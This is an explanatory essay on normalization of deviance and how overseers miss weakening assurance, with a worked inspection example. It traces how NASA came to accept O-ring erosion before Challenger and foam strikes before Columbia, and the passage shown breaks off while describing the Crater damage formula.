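# Normalization of deviance and why overseers miss the gradual weakening of assurance

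## What assurance is and what normalization of deviance means

Normalization of deviance happens when people in an organization come to treat repeated departures from a standard as acceptable through their ordinary procedures. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the concept while studying the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which NASA launched in 1986 with a booster rocket flaw that its engineers had known about for years. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996, enlarged edition 2015), her book on the disaster, describes "an incremental descent into poor judgment". Writers on aviation and medicine have since used the idea.

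The process matters most to people who judge work they do not do themselves. A regulator or company board learns about an organization largely from its own reports, and the people who write them may be the same people whose sense of what is normal has shifted.

### The two shuttle losses

*Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, headed by former Attorney General William Rogers, traced the loss to a joint between the two lower segments of the right solid rocket motor, where rubber-like seals called O-rings failed to hold back hot gas. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised against launching in the cold, but their managers overruled them.

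*Columbia* broke up on February 1, 2003, sixteen minutes before its scheduled landing, and again a crew of seven died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces the physical cause to a piece of insulating foam that came off the external fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and struck the front edge of the left wing. On re-entry, superheated air entered through the breach and melted the aluminum structure until the wing failed. The Board also concluded that the program's management practices were "as much a cause" as the foam. Vaughan wrote the chapter that compares the two accidents.

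### Assurance, and a school refrigerator

Assurance is the evidence and argument that a system or organization is performing as it should. The argument is as necessary as the evidence, because measurements assure nobody until someone connects them to a claim. The ISO/IEC/IEEE vocabulary standard (2019) likewise combines a claim, the evidence for it, and the reasoning that connects them. When the claim is that a system is safe enough for a stated use, engineers call the documented argument a safety case. An overseer is a person or body that must judge an organization's work mainly from what the organization reports. Senior managers, customers and voters are all overseers in this sense.

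Suppose a school kitchen has a refrigerator that must stay at 5°C or below. If it reads higher, the cook must check the food and record what she finds in a log. At the end of each month, she sends the head teacher a sheet confirming that food storage is in order. The sheet and the log that supports it are assurance. The head teacher, who has never opened the refrigerator, is an overseer.

One morning the thermometer reads 6°C. This is an anomaly, an observed result that departs from what the design or standard predicted. The cook checks the milk, finds nothing wrong with it, makes her note and carries on. The following week the thermometer reads 6°C again, and then 7°C. By now she is comparing the new reading with 6°C instead of the 5°C in the rule. Her baseline, the reference against which people judge whether a new result is normal, has moved from the number in the rule to the number from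 last week. It could have stayed at 5°C if someone had fixed it in advance and kept going back to it.

Suppose the cook then telephones the catering company, and the area manager signs a form that lets the kitchen run the refrigerator at up to 8°C until it is repaired in the spring. The form is a waiver, which is formal permission to proceed without meeting a requirement. If the refrigerator fails one night when it happens to hold only butter, that is a near miss, an event that caused no harm but could have if circumstances had been slightly different. The head teacher still receives the monthly sheet as before. Nobody has lied to her, and the cook has followed all the rules.

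### What Vaughan means by deviance

Vaughan uses "normalization of deviance" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech, where it often means that staff have fallen into cutting corners. The deviance that interested her at NASA began with hardware that behaved in ways the organization's own design specifications did not allow. Her chapter in NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) describes how managers and engineers accepted the first such event, then accepted repeats, concluding after each examination that the departure from predicted performance was normal. Each acceptance set a precedent for the next. Deviance in this sense is therefore a departure from the organization's own technical expectations, not from an outsider's idea of good conduct.

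The acceptance also followed official procedure. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission, was astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" on pre-launch engineering charts for the boosters, and accused NASA officials of playing Russian roulette. Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, reports that she found the same words on charts for other parts of the shuttle, and then found a 1981 NASA document, written before the first shuttle flight, that explained them. Because the shuttle was experimental, some risk would remain after engineers had done all they could, and before every launch they had to decide whether that remaining risk was acceptable. The phrase on the charts indicated that someone had completed this procedure.

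The word "waiver" caused a similar confusion. Commission members were angry that a NASA manager had repeatedly waived a formal launch constraint on the boosters, because they took "waive" to mean "ignore". Inside the agency, a waiver was a signed and recorded document that allowed an exception after an extra review. NASA's *Waiver Process*, a set of slides from a later period, defines a waiver as "a written authorization allowing relief from a requirement". Even "deviation" is an approved category in one NASA policy directive, under which staff must document permitted relief from a requirement as either a deviation or a waiver.

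An auditor checking the files for broken rules would therefore have found the required signatures, though this does not make the decisions good.

### The amoral calculator

The rival explanation is that managers are amoral calculators who know a practice is dangerous and trade safety for gain. This is the natural first guess after a disaster, and Vaughan made it too. She told Columbia Magazine that the commission's report seemed to her to show "amoral, calculating managers who threw caution to the wind". She had been working on corporate crime and wanted a case of misconduct by an organization that was not seeking profit.

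In the thirteenth month of the project, she picked the three most controversial alleged rule violations and studied them closely. She had taken them for violations, but all three were "completely consistent with NASA rules", she told Davies (1996) in *Risk in the rules*. She threw out her hypothesis and began again, reconstructing the booster decisions in order from 1977. She concluded that the accident came from mistake and conformity. The engineers who opposed the final launch had prepared the earlier analyses that found the O-ring damage acceptable.

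There are good reasons to prefer Vaughan's account of those earlier years to the commission's. The commission had three months. Its members searched a huge archive by keyword, which separated documents from their context. Fifteen working engineers took part in the teleconference on the eve of the launch, but the commission called only the seven who had opposed launching to testify. Vaughan spent about nine years on her book and could draw on more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and the transcripts of 160 interviews.

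Still, Vaughan's account does not refute everything in the official one. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA had minimized the joint problems in management briefings and reports as those problems grew, and that those who decided to launch did not know the recent history of the O-rings. Vaughan attributes such gaps to how the organization worked, while the commission attributed them more to people, and a reader can accept much of both explanations. Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who argued hardest against the launch, read her draft and told her, "You make us sound like puppets." He had a point, because an explanation in which everyone conforms leaves little room for the man who objected. The more modest claim that normalization of deviance does not require bad faith still holds, though the two can coexist.

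Normalization of deviance makes both deterrence and questioning less effective for overseers. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), Vaughan points out that the legal and administrative control of organizations relies heavily on the threat of punishment, which presumes that people weigh the consequences before they misbehave. That threat doesn't deter an engineer who believes she has followed every rule. When overseers ask questions, a determined investigator may get the truth out of someone who knowingly broke the rules, but where deviance has become normal, people who are asked whether the system is safe will sincerely say yes.

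Vaughan's explanation of how this comes about has three parts, and she thinks no one of them sufficient alone:

- **Decisions by working groups.** The people closest to the hardware judge each anomaly tolerable on the strength of the last, and so build up a shared belief that the risk is acceptable.
- **A culture of production.** Budgets, schedules and the habits of the engineering profession make carrying on the ordinary thing to do, for engineers as much as for managers.
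- **Structural secrecy.** Division of labor, hierarchy and reporting rules keep people from knowing what others know, without anyone hiding it.

### Worse performance and weaker evidence

A system can perform worse, and the evidence about its performance can get weaker. These two declines are easy to confuse, but either can happen without the other. The school refrigerator may hold a steady 4°C while its log becomes worthless, because the thermometer has drifted or the cook has begun filling in Friday's reading on Monday. The refrigerator may also warm up week by week while an accurate log clearly shows the failure.

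The shuttle program suffered from both declines. Hardware departed from its specifications and engineers recorded it, but the people who could have stopped the flights did not learn how serious the departures were. The weakening of evidence is more troublesome for an overseer, because she relies on evidence to learn of the other decline. It also produces no symptom of its own. Milk eventually sours in a warm refrigerator, but it stays fresh in a sound one even if the log is bad.

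One way to measure the strength of an overseer's position is the detection probability, which is the chance that she would find a report false if it were false, given her time, skill and access. It depends on both the report and the overseer. A specialist with a free week might be very likely to find an error in a page of engineering data that a board member with ten minutes would almost certainly miss. A report is practically unverifiable when the detection probability is too low for the overseer's acceptance to be much evidence that the report is true. Such a report may be true, but she would probably have accepted it even if it were false.

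Suppose an inspector receives a sheet from each of 100 school kitchens every year. Every sheet carries the same sentence, "Food storage is in order," and each year 20 of the sheets are false. The inspector never rejects a true one. In the first year she visits unannounced with her own thermometer and catches a false sheet 80% of the time. Then her workload grows, and each year she makes one sensible change to reduce her work.

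| Year | How she checks a sheet | Detection probability | False sheets caught | Chance that an accepted sheet is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unannounced visit, own thermometer | 80% | 16 of 20 | 4.8% |
| 2 | Visit by appointment, own thermometer | 60% | 12 of 20 | 9.1% |
| 3 | Visit by appointment, kitchen's thermometer | 40% | 8 of 20 | 13.0% |
| 4 | No visit, reads the daily log | 20% | 4 of 20 | 16.7% |
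| 5 | No visit, reads the monthly sheet | 10% | 2 of 20 | 18.4% |

The last column is the number of false sheets she accepts divided by the total number she accepts, which is 4 out of 84 in the first year and 18 out of 98 in the fifth. If she checked nothing, the figure would be 20%. By the fifth year, her approval lowers the chance that a sheet is false only from 20% to 18.4%, so her checking achieves little. The wording of the sheets has not changed, and neither have the kitchens. But her records show the number of offenders falling from 16 to 2, which she could understandably take as a sign that standards are rising.

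How much assurance an overseer needs depends on the stakes and on what else she knows. If she had independent reasons to think only one sheet in a hundred was false, a weak check would do little harm. But she would then be relying on those reasons rather than on the sheets, and she would need a way to notice if they stopped being true.

Investigators could trace the steps toward *Challenger* and *Columbia* in order because they knew where the steps had led. In her NASA chapter, Vaughan warns against relying on this hindsight, since the decisions made sense to the people making them. The inspector doesn't know how things will turn out. She has this year's sheets, which match last year's, and many of the people who filled them in sincerely believe them. Could an overseer in her position see assurance weakening while it was happening?

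## How O-ring damage came to be accepted before Challenger

The shuttle's booster joint is a good case to study because NASA recorded most of its judgments about the joint, and the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later set them out flight by flight.

### What the two rings were for

Each booster was a stack of steel cylinders packed with solid fuel. At the launch site, workers joined the cylinders by fitting the rim of one (the tang) into a U-shaped groove on the next (the clevis). Two rubber O-rings ran around each of these field joints, one behind the other, with putty on the inner side to keep hot gas away from them. At ignition, the gas would push on the putty and compress the air behind it, which would press the first (primary) ring into the gap between the metal surfaces. If the primary ring failed, the pressure would seat the secondary ring in the same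 way. The nozzle joint also had a primary and a secondary ring.

Thiokol had adapted the design from the Titan III, a very reliable Air Force rocket with only one O-ring in each joint. The Titan's insulation fitted tightly enough to keep most of the pressure off its ring, while Thiokol's rings had only putty in front of them. Thiokol's tang also bent more easily under pressure because it had to be longer to make room for the second ring, which looked like added safety.

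Neither NASA nor Thiokol originally expected hot gas to touch the booster's O-rings at all.

### The early tests and the first erosion

In 1977 Thiokol pressurized a motor case with water to about one and a half times its working pressure. The joint's tang and clevis bent apart by as much as 0.052 inches, although the design analysis had predicted that they would bend toward each other and squeeze the O-rings harder. Thiokol's engineers doubted that this "joint rotation" would cause significant trouble and scheduled no further tests to check.

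Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters, disagreed. Leon Ray wrote in October 1977 that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable", and recommended redesigning the tang. He also drafted two memos for his branch chief to sign, and in the first he warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". NASA settled for larger O-rings and thicker shims, the metal strips that tightened the joint, and in 1980 its specialists declared the safety factors adequate. That November NASA classified the joint as Criticality 1R, where R stood for redundant, or having a backup. Yet NASA wrote in the same entry that nobody knew whether the secondary ring would seal once the motor passed about 40% of its maximum expected pressure.

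The second shuttle flight, in November 1981, came back with 0.053 inches of erosion on a primary O-ring, the deepest engineers ever found on a primary ring in a recovered field joint. Thiokol later blamed blow holes in the putty, which focused the hot gas into a jet. The third flight came back with no O-ring damage.

Vaughan (2024), in *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*, calls this first acceptance the critical decision. The engineers had expected no damage, found some, and judged it tolerable, and their later analyses built on that judgment. Any erosion had previously meant that the joint was not working as designed, but after November 1981 the engineers were arguing about how much erosion was too much, and that kind of limit can be raised a little at a time.

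There was hardly a decision about the O-ring erosion for an overseer to challenge. The Commission found that no level of the review for the third flight considered the erosion, and that Marshall did not enter it in its problem-tracking system. The third flight had no damage, but this did not show that anyone had fixed the problem, since Thiokol only began its putty tests some months later.

### A backup that nobody could count on

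Tests in 1982 finally persuaded Marshall's managers that Ray had been right about the secondary ring. In December, in a rare move toward caution, they changed the joint's official classification from Criticality 1R to Criticality 1, which meant that a leak past the primary ring could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew.

But the shuttle's rules required a system like this to survive a single failure, so the joint now needed a waiver. Michael Weeks, a senior official at NASA headquarters, signed one on March 28, 1983, a week before the sixth flight. Two other officials told investigators that NASA approved the waiver so the flight could go ahead. Weeks denied any connection to the flight and said people in the program regarded the boosters as one of their smallest worries.

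People's beliefs about the joint hardly changed. Glynn Lunney, then the shuttle program manager, approved the waiver on the assumption that the secondary ring would work unless the parts' dimensions happened to combine badly. Howard McIntosh, the Thiokol engineer who wrote the justification for flying with a single working ring, told investigators that he had thought the joint was already 1R. Some tracking documents kept the old classification for years. So the same people could treat the joint as having one seal in the official paperwork but rely on the second seal whenever the first was damaged.

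### A limit, and a test that did harm

In February 1984 the tenth flight returned with erosion in both a field joint and a nozzle joint. This time Thiokol filed a problem report. It calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and in a laboratory test a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still held. The worst predicted damage was therefore about 5% less than the most damage a ring had been shown to survive. Marshall's entry on the problem was "Remedial action-none required", and NASA flew again in April, accepting that some erosion might occur. Headquarters asked for a formal review of the joints in April too, but did not get the final response until August 1985.

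The leak test meant to confirm the seals was making the erosion worse. After assembling a joint, technicians pumped air between the two rings to check for leaks. At low pressure the putty could hide a leaking ring, so NASA and Thiokol raised the pressure in stages to 200 pounds per square inch. The higher pressure blew holes in the putty, which let in jets of hot gas during launch. While the field joints were tested at lower pressures, only one of the first nine flights had a field-joint anomaly. Once they were tested at 200 pounds, more than half of flights did. The share of flights with nozzle-joint damage rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88% as the test pressure increased. Thiokol's Brian Russell had suspected the connection by April 1984, but the higher pressure stayed in use because it gave firmer proof that a ring was sealing when it was checked.

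### The cold flight and the constraint

On January 24, 1985, a shuttle launched with its O-rings at 53°F, colder than on any earlier flight. Gas blew past the primary rings in two field joints, and heat reached a secondary ring for the first time. In *Pre-Disaster Background*, Boisjoly describes finding long arcs of blackened grease between the seals. Thiokol told Marshall in February that cold had made this leakage more likely and that the next flight might behave the same way, yet it concluded that the condition is "not desirable but is acceptable", partly because it expected the secondary ring to hold. The reference to temperature had disappeared by the time the matter reached headquarters.

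Thiokol then measured how well a squeezed ring sprang back when the metal moved away from it. At 100°F the ring never lost contact, and at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes. In flight, the secondary ring had only a fraction of a second to seal.

In June, Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint from a late April flight and found worse damage. The primary ring had lost 0.171 inches and had never sealed. The secondary ring had held but had lost 0.032 inches. The engineers explained that their 0.090-inch maximum applied only to a ring that sealed, and that a leak check at 100 pounds per square inch had failed to expose this one. They would use 200 in future. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, later suggested to Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, that if the analysis had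 failed for the nozzle joint, the similar analysis for the field joint was suspect too. Mulloy answered that the field joints were already checked at the higher pressure.

In July Marshall placed a launch constraint on the boosters, and Mulloy waived it for each of the six flights before *Challenger* and for *Challenger* itself. NASA waivers were normally signed and recorded, but the Commission found no mention of the constraint or its waivers in any flight review briefing. NASA's rules also required Marshall to report launch constraints to the program manager's level, yet the senior shuttle managers did not know about the constraint or the waivers. In December, Thiokol proposed closing the problem in the tracking system. When the Commission asked Russell why he would close a problem he was still trying to fix, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before *Challenger* flew,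 an entry in the system marked the problem closed. Mulloy testified that the entry was a mistake.

### How the baseline moved

Vaughan found the same five steps in each round: a sign of danger, an official acknowledgment of it, a review of the evidence, an official acceptance of the risk, and a launch.

| What engineers found | Argument for flying | What later flights were judged against |
|---|---|---|
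| November 1981: erosion of a primary ring | Blow holes in the putty caused it | Some erosion, since the joint had held |
| February 1984: erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | A ring can lose at most 0.090 inches and still seals with 0.095 missing | Erosion of up to 0.090 inches |
| January 1985: gas past two primary rings, heat on a secondary | Exposure is brief and the secondary ring will hold | Gas past a primary ring, if the secondary holds |
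| April 1985 flight: a primary ring that never sealed | The leak check was too weak to expose it | Damage of this kind, if the joint passes at 200 pounds |

One commissioner suggested to Mulloy that NASA had raised its limit on acceptable damage for flight as the damage got worse. Mulloy agreed that this was true of the primary O-ring that never sealed.

Ignorance among senior managers explains only part of this. On August 19, 1985, managers from Thiokol and Marshall briefed headquarters on every known case of erosion. Their paper described the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint as the most critical problem, but concluded that it was safe to keep flying. Headquarters accepted that conclusion. The Commission thought the history in the briefing was detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight.

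### The night before the launch

On January 27, 1986, forecasters expected a low of about 18°F at the launch site. Thiokol's engineers were alarmed, and the company arranged a teleconference with NASA. The main session began at 8:45 p.m., with 34 people taking part from Thiokol's plant in Utah, the Kennedy Space Center in Florida and Marshall in Alabama. Vaughan stresses that NASA had never launched in such cold, that it normally made launch decisions in face-to-face reviews two weeks ahead, and that Thiokol had never before recommended against a launch.

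Boisjoly argued that a cold ring would be harder and move too slowly into the gap as it opened. He compared it to shoving a brick rather than a sponge into a crack. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, then recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F.

The charts gave weak support for the recommended minimum launch temperature, which was just the temperature of the coldest flight so far. The engineers had divided up the work in a hurry, and Vaughan reports that some of them wrote the recommendation without seeing data that others were still preparing. Soot had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F, and a ring had sealed at 30°F in two tests, though these used a test device and not a real joint. When asked to quantify his concern, Boisjoly said he could not. Comparing the damaged flights with the undamaged ones would have helped his case, but nobody did this.

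George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one. He said the criterion might force NASA to wait until April.

Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Arnold Thompson, who supervised the design of the motor cases, sketched the joint for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both stopped when they saw that they weren't persuading the managers. By Boisjoly's account, Jerald Mason, the senior vice president, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers then decided to recommend launch. They reasoned that the primary ring could survive three times the worst erosion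 seen so far. They also counted on the secondary ring to seal if the primary did not, although NASA had officially stopped relying on the secondary three years earlier.

When the call resumed, a Thiokol manager read out the new recommendation. Stanley Reinartz, who ran the shuttle projects office at Marshall, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Vaughan found that people in Florida and Alabama did not know that Thiokol's engineers still objected, and that the engineers did not know that people at the other sites had supported them and were getting ready to cancel the launch.

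Reinartz decided not to take the argument to Arnold Aldrich, by then the shuttle program manager, or to Jesse Moore, the headquarters official who chaired the final flight review. Neither heard about it before the launch. Mulloy told the Commission that the issue belonged to his level of management, that his level had resolved it, and that it had violated no launch criterion.

### Proving that it would fail

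Thiokol normally had to convince Marshall that its motor was ready to fly. That evening, Lund testified, he found himself trying to prove that it was not: "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." He said he did not recognize the reversal until days later. Feynman pointed out at the hearing that five of the six field joints held on *Challenger* itself, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong. At most, the engineers could have shown that failure had become more likely.

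The reversal was easy to miss because Marshall already had a technical argument for flying, built up over several years, and anyone who wanted to stop had to overturn it. Vaughan writes that engineers in NASA's culture were also required to support every launch recommendation, for or against, with quantitative data. No shuttle had flown with its O-rings below 53°F, so the engineers who opposed the launch had few numbers to offer. This lack of data counted against them, though it could equally have been a reason not to launch.

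While his colleagues were off the line, Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at Kennedy, said he doubted that every part of the motor had qualified for temperatures as low as 40°F. He asked how NASA could accept a recommendation to fly below that. Mulloy replied that the limit referred to the average temperature of the propellant. McDonald thought this absurd, because so much propellant would barely cool even in extreme cold. He added that if anything went wrong, he would not want to explain the decision to a board of inquiry.

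The next morning, Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told NASA that it could not assure a safe flight with ice on the launch pad, and NASA went ahead with the launch. The Commission found Rockwell's advice ambiguous and concluded that ice did not cause the accident, but it noted that NASA again seemed to want a contractor to prove that launching was unsafe.

### What the managers knew

The Commission concluded that Thiokol's management reversed itself at Marshall's urging, against the views of its engineers, "in order to accommodate a major customer". It also criticized Marshall's tendency to keep serious problems to itself. Boisjoly was harsher, calling the off-line discussion an "unethical decision-making forum" in *Ethical Decisions*, and he sued both Thiokol and NASA. McDonald testified that NASA had found the original recommendation unacceptable and directed Thiokol to reassess it, but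 Mulloy denied giving any such direction. Mulloy and Hardy also remembered McDonald asking his colleagues to bear in mind that the secondary ring would be in position to seal, which Hardy took as an argument for launching.

Vaughan argues that the launch decision repeated the same process, and that everyone followed the usual rules even though those rules did not fit the situation.

A memo that Boisjoly wrote to Lund on July 31, 1985 is the hardest document to reconcile with Vaughan's reading. He said the company had "mistakenly accepted" flying without fear of failure. If the damage seen in the nozzle joint occurred in a field joint, he wrote, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held, and failure would mean loss of life. Vaughan replies that "catastrophe", the word he used, was a routine NASA category that covered more than 700 shuttle parts and no longer alarmed people. That may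 be true of the word, but Boisjoly also wrote of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight, which is not routine wording. The copy published by the Online Ethics Center lists only Thiokol people as recipients, so the memo is good evidence of what Thiokol's managers had been told, but much weaker evidence of what NASA's managers had been told.

Vaughan similarly argues that the Commission misrepresented Ray's 1977 memo, because Ray called "no change" unacceptable, not the design itself, and later helped carry out the options he had listed. But the Commission's chapter on the history of the joint quotes Ray's phrase correctly. The early objections were also stronger than she allows, since the second memo he drafted, in 1979, called Thiokol's position on the adequacy of the design "completely unacceptable".

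Her account of the years in between is better supported. Boisjoly himself testified that he had been comfortable continuing to fly under normal conditions, within the range of past experience. Robert Ebeling, another Thiokol manager, had come to believe that the company should ship no more motors until it fixed the joint. Asked whether he had voiced this concern, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people." Thiokol set up a task force in August 1985, and in October Ebeling began a report on its lack of support with the word "HELP!" Even so, Thiokol's official advice was still that it was safe to fly.

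The claim that everyone followed the rules is harder to defend, because Marshall did not report the launch constraint as NASA required. Aldrich also testified that critical problems were supposed to come to him. Mulloy and Reinartz's failure to tell him about the teleconference was understandable, but it still broke the rules. They probably didn't tell him because they thought the matter was settled, as one would expect after years of accepting O-ring damage.

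Whether "managers knew" depends on which managers and which facts are meant. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of Marshall, reports the Commission's view that managers at Marshall and Thiokol "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous, a phrase that combines two quite different accusations. *NASA Virtue Ethics* (2020) goes further, saying that top management at both organizations launched against the engineers' recommendation. That is accurate for Thiokol, where the four managers who reversed the recommendation had just heard Boisjoly and Thompson object. Mulloy, Reinartz and Hardy knew that Thiokol had advised against launching and then withdrawn the advice. Moore and Aldrich knew of neither the advice nor its withdrawal. Nothing in the testimony suggests that any of them expected to lose the shuttle.

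Managers overrode a warning, and years of accepted damage had given them seemingly sound technical reasons to do so. William Lucas, Marshall's director, heard at 5 a.m. that Thiokol had raised a concern and that Thiokol and Marshall had resolved it. He told the Commission that he would have objected if he had known that almost all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch. Boisjoly testified that nobody had polled him before the final recommendation went out.

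## How foam strikes came to be accepted before Columbia

NASA spent 32 months redesigning the booster joint after *Challenger*, and the shuttle then flew 87 missions without losing a crew. Insulating foam came off the external tank on most of those missions. Engineers had measured O-ring damage to a thousandth of an inch, but they had no comparable figures for foam. They handled each incident mainly by classifying it, and how they classified it determined how much more work they had to do.

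### A requirement that no flight met

The external tank held liquid hydrogen at −423°F, so an inch or two of foam covered it to keep ice from forming and breaking off at launch. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), NASA's specification allowed no debris from the critical zone of the tank, except material that normally wears away in the heat of ascent. The designers therefore assumed that only tiny pieces would hit the orbiter, and required its heat shield to withstand impacts of up to 0.006 foot-pounds, about the energy of a penny dropped from one foot.

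*Columbia*'s first flight, in April 1981, violated the requirement. Technicians had to replace more than 300 heat-shield tiles, and engineers said they would have struggled to clear the shuttle for launch if they had known how much debris to expect. Debris damaged the orbiter on every later flight. Cameras recorded foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions for which NASA had pictures, and orbiters returned with an average of 143 gouges in their tiles.

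Some of the largest pieces came from the bipod ramps, hand-shaped wedges of foam around the fittings that joined the orbiter to the front of the tank. The left ramp lost foam on at least seven flights, about a tenth of those with pictures clear enough to show whether it had. NASA found two of the seven only after the Board asked it to go back through its film.

### The labels

| Label | NASA's meaning | What managers could stop doing |
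|---|---|---|
| In-flight anomaly | Before the next launch, a named organization must resolve the problem or prove that it does not threaten the vehicle or crew | Nothing, until someone closed the anomaly |
| In-family | The problem has happened before, and engineers have analyzed and understood it | Looking for a new explanation each time |
| Accepted risk | The threat is understood, cannot be completely eliminated, and is unlikely to recur | Removing the hazard before flying |
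| No safety-of-flight issue | The threat is understood and does not endanger the vehicle or crew | Treating the problem as a hazard at all |

The right-hand column is an inference from what managers did once a label was in place.

All three reassuring labels required someone to understand the problem, but nobody at NASA understood why the foam came off. Tests after the accident indicated that two mechanisms engineers had long blamed could not occur under launch conditions. "Accepted risk" also required that the circumstances be unlikely to recur, which was not true of foam loss.

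### From hazard to maintenance

In June 1983 a piece of foam measuring 19 by 12 inches came off the left ramp during a *Challenger* flight. NASA declared an in-flight anomaly and closed it before the next launch because technicians had repaired the orbiter. NASA recorded no correction of the cause in the closing paperwork. It already budgeted for replacing tiles after every mission, so foam damage was easy to add to the "turnaround" work done between flights.

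A near miss in December 1988 did not change this. Debris from the nose cap of a booster hit *Atlantis*, leaving 707 marks and knocking off a tile. Mission Control asked the crew to inspect the damage with a camera on the shuttle's robotic arm. The missing tile happened to cover a thick aluminum plate. Without that plate, hot gas might have burned through on re-entry. NASA switched to a better nose-cap material and closed the anomaly.

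In June 1992 a 26-by-10-inch piece of the left ramp came off, and *Columbia* returned with the largest area of tile damage in the program's history. Two NASA offices opened separate anomalies for this event. The office responsible for how the shuttle's parts worked together closed its anomaly as an "accepted flight risk", while the tank project closed the other as "not considered a flight or safety issue". Only the first classification treated the event as dangerous, but both allowed the next shuttle to fly.

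That year NASA also launched a shuttle for the first time with a debris anomaly from the previous flight still open. In 1993 it closed two more anomalies partly because it judged the debris to be in-family.

NASA could still react when foam loss was unusually bad. After a flight in November 1997 left 109 marks more than an inch across, engineers called the damage "out-of-family", meaning outside their experience. The tank project tried fixes over nine missions. NASA then closed the anomaly because foam loss had fallen to an "acceptable level", which was roughly the level before 1997. By then NASA was judging foam loss against recent experience, so it treated a return to the earlier level as a solution even though the specification still allowed no debris.

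### October 2002

On October 7, 2002, a piece of the left ramp about a foot long came off as *Atlantis* climbed. It hit the ring that joined one of the boosters to the tank and tore a gouge three inches deep in the ring's insulation. The engineers who reviewed the launch film recommended classifying the loss as an in-flight anomaly, as NASA had done with every earlier ramp loss it knew of. The review board, chaired by shuttle program manager Ron Dittemore, instead assigned the tank project an "action" to find the cause and suggest a fix.

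NASA could launch again before an action was complete. This one was due on December 5, after the launch planned for November 10, and managers later moved the due date past *Columbia*'s January flight. The Board thought the schedule had probably influenced the managers. The November flight was due to bring home a space station crew nearing its 180-day limit in orbit, and NASA headquarters was so intent on finishing a stage of the station by February 19, 2004 that it had sent managers a screensaver counting down to that date.

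At the readiness review on October 31, the tank project argued that foam had never caused "safety of flight" damage in 112 flights, that experienced workers had applied it, and that the ramp's design had not changed. The design had in fact changed. The headquarters safety office estimated a 99% chance that the ramps would keep their foam on the next flight. In its calculation, the office included the right ramp, which had never been seen to lose foam, and left out three known losses from the left ramp.

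The reviewers objected mainly to the wording. One engineering manager later recalled that they had "severely wire brushed" the tank project for saying that foam had never been a safety-of-flight issue. They insisted on the term "accepted risk" and then approved the flight, with no change to the tank and no completed analysis of the cause. Because the October foam loss was classified only as an action, the rules did not require anyone to raise it at *Columbia*'s own readiness review, and the documents from that review do not mention it.

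### Three requests for pictures

*Columbia* launched on January 16, 2003. The next morning the film reviewers saw a large piece of debris hit the left wing. They had no clear view of the impact, partly because one camera was out of focus. Their chairman, Bob Page, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy Space Center, about getting military pictures of the wing in orbit. United Space Alliance, the contractor that ran most shuttle operations, classed the strike as out-of-family, and NASA and contractor engineers formed a Debris Assessment Team to analyze it.

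The team soon decided it needed pictures too. On January 21 a contractor manager passed on the team's concern by telephone, and Rodney Rocha, its NASA co-chair, emailed his managers to ask, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?"

Hale called a Defense Department representative the next morning. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team overseeing the flight, heard about the inquiries and asked several colleagues whether anyone had a "requirement" for pictures. They knew of none, but she did not ask the Debris Assessment Team. NASA canceled its request to the military within 90 minutes of making it.

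The engineers on the team took this as a refusal of their own request. They understood that they would have to show a "mandatory" need, but nobody had told them how. They wanted pictures to find out how bad the damage was, but apparently had to prove it was bad to get them. Rocha drafted an email that called the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" but did not send it because he did not want to go over his managers' heads.

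According to notes the Board obtained, Ham said that nothing could be done even if pictures showed damage. NASA later studied this at the Board's request and found that *Columbia*'s crew could have stretched their supplies until February 15, and that ground crews working around the clock could have had *Atlantis* ready to launch by February 10. The Board called a rescue challenging but feasible if managers had recognized the damage within the first week.

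Meanwhile, people had begun to describe the strike differently. By January 20, a log entry had compared the debris with October's, and on January 22 a safety manager in Houston told a colleague at headquarters that he had heard the strike was in-family. The Debris Assessment Team did not present its analysis until January 24.

The managers knew that foam could be dangerous. On January 22 Ham asked whether they could say that foam was too light ever to endanger the orbiter. Lambert Austin, who headed the office that had accepted the risk in 1992, answered "NO" and explained how a strike could lead to structural failure. Calvin Schomburg, a tile specialist whom managers trusted, wrote that damage at any of 200 to 400 tile locations could destroy the vehicle, though he expected only a few gouged tiles this time. The managers were wrong to be confident about this strike without having seen the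 wing.

### What Crater predicted

To estimate the damage, a Boeing engineer used a formula called Crater, which predicts how deeply debris will penetrate a tile. For debris of a given shape and density, the predicted depth is proportional to the debris's diameter. It also grows with the two-thirds power of the amount by which the debris's speed into the tile exceeds the speed needed to break the tile's coating. Engineers had fitted a constant in the formula to results from tests with projectiles no larger than 3 cubic inches. The foam that hit *Columbia* was about 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times as large. The engineer had used Crater only twice before.

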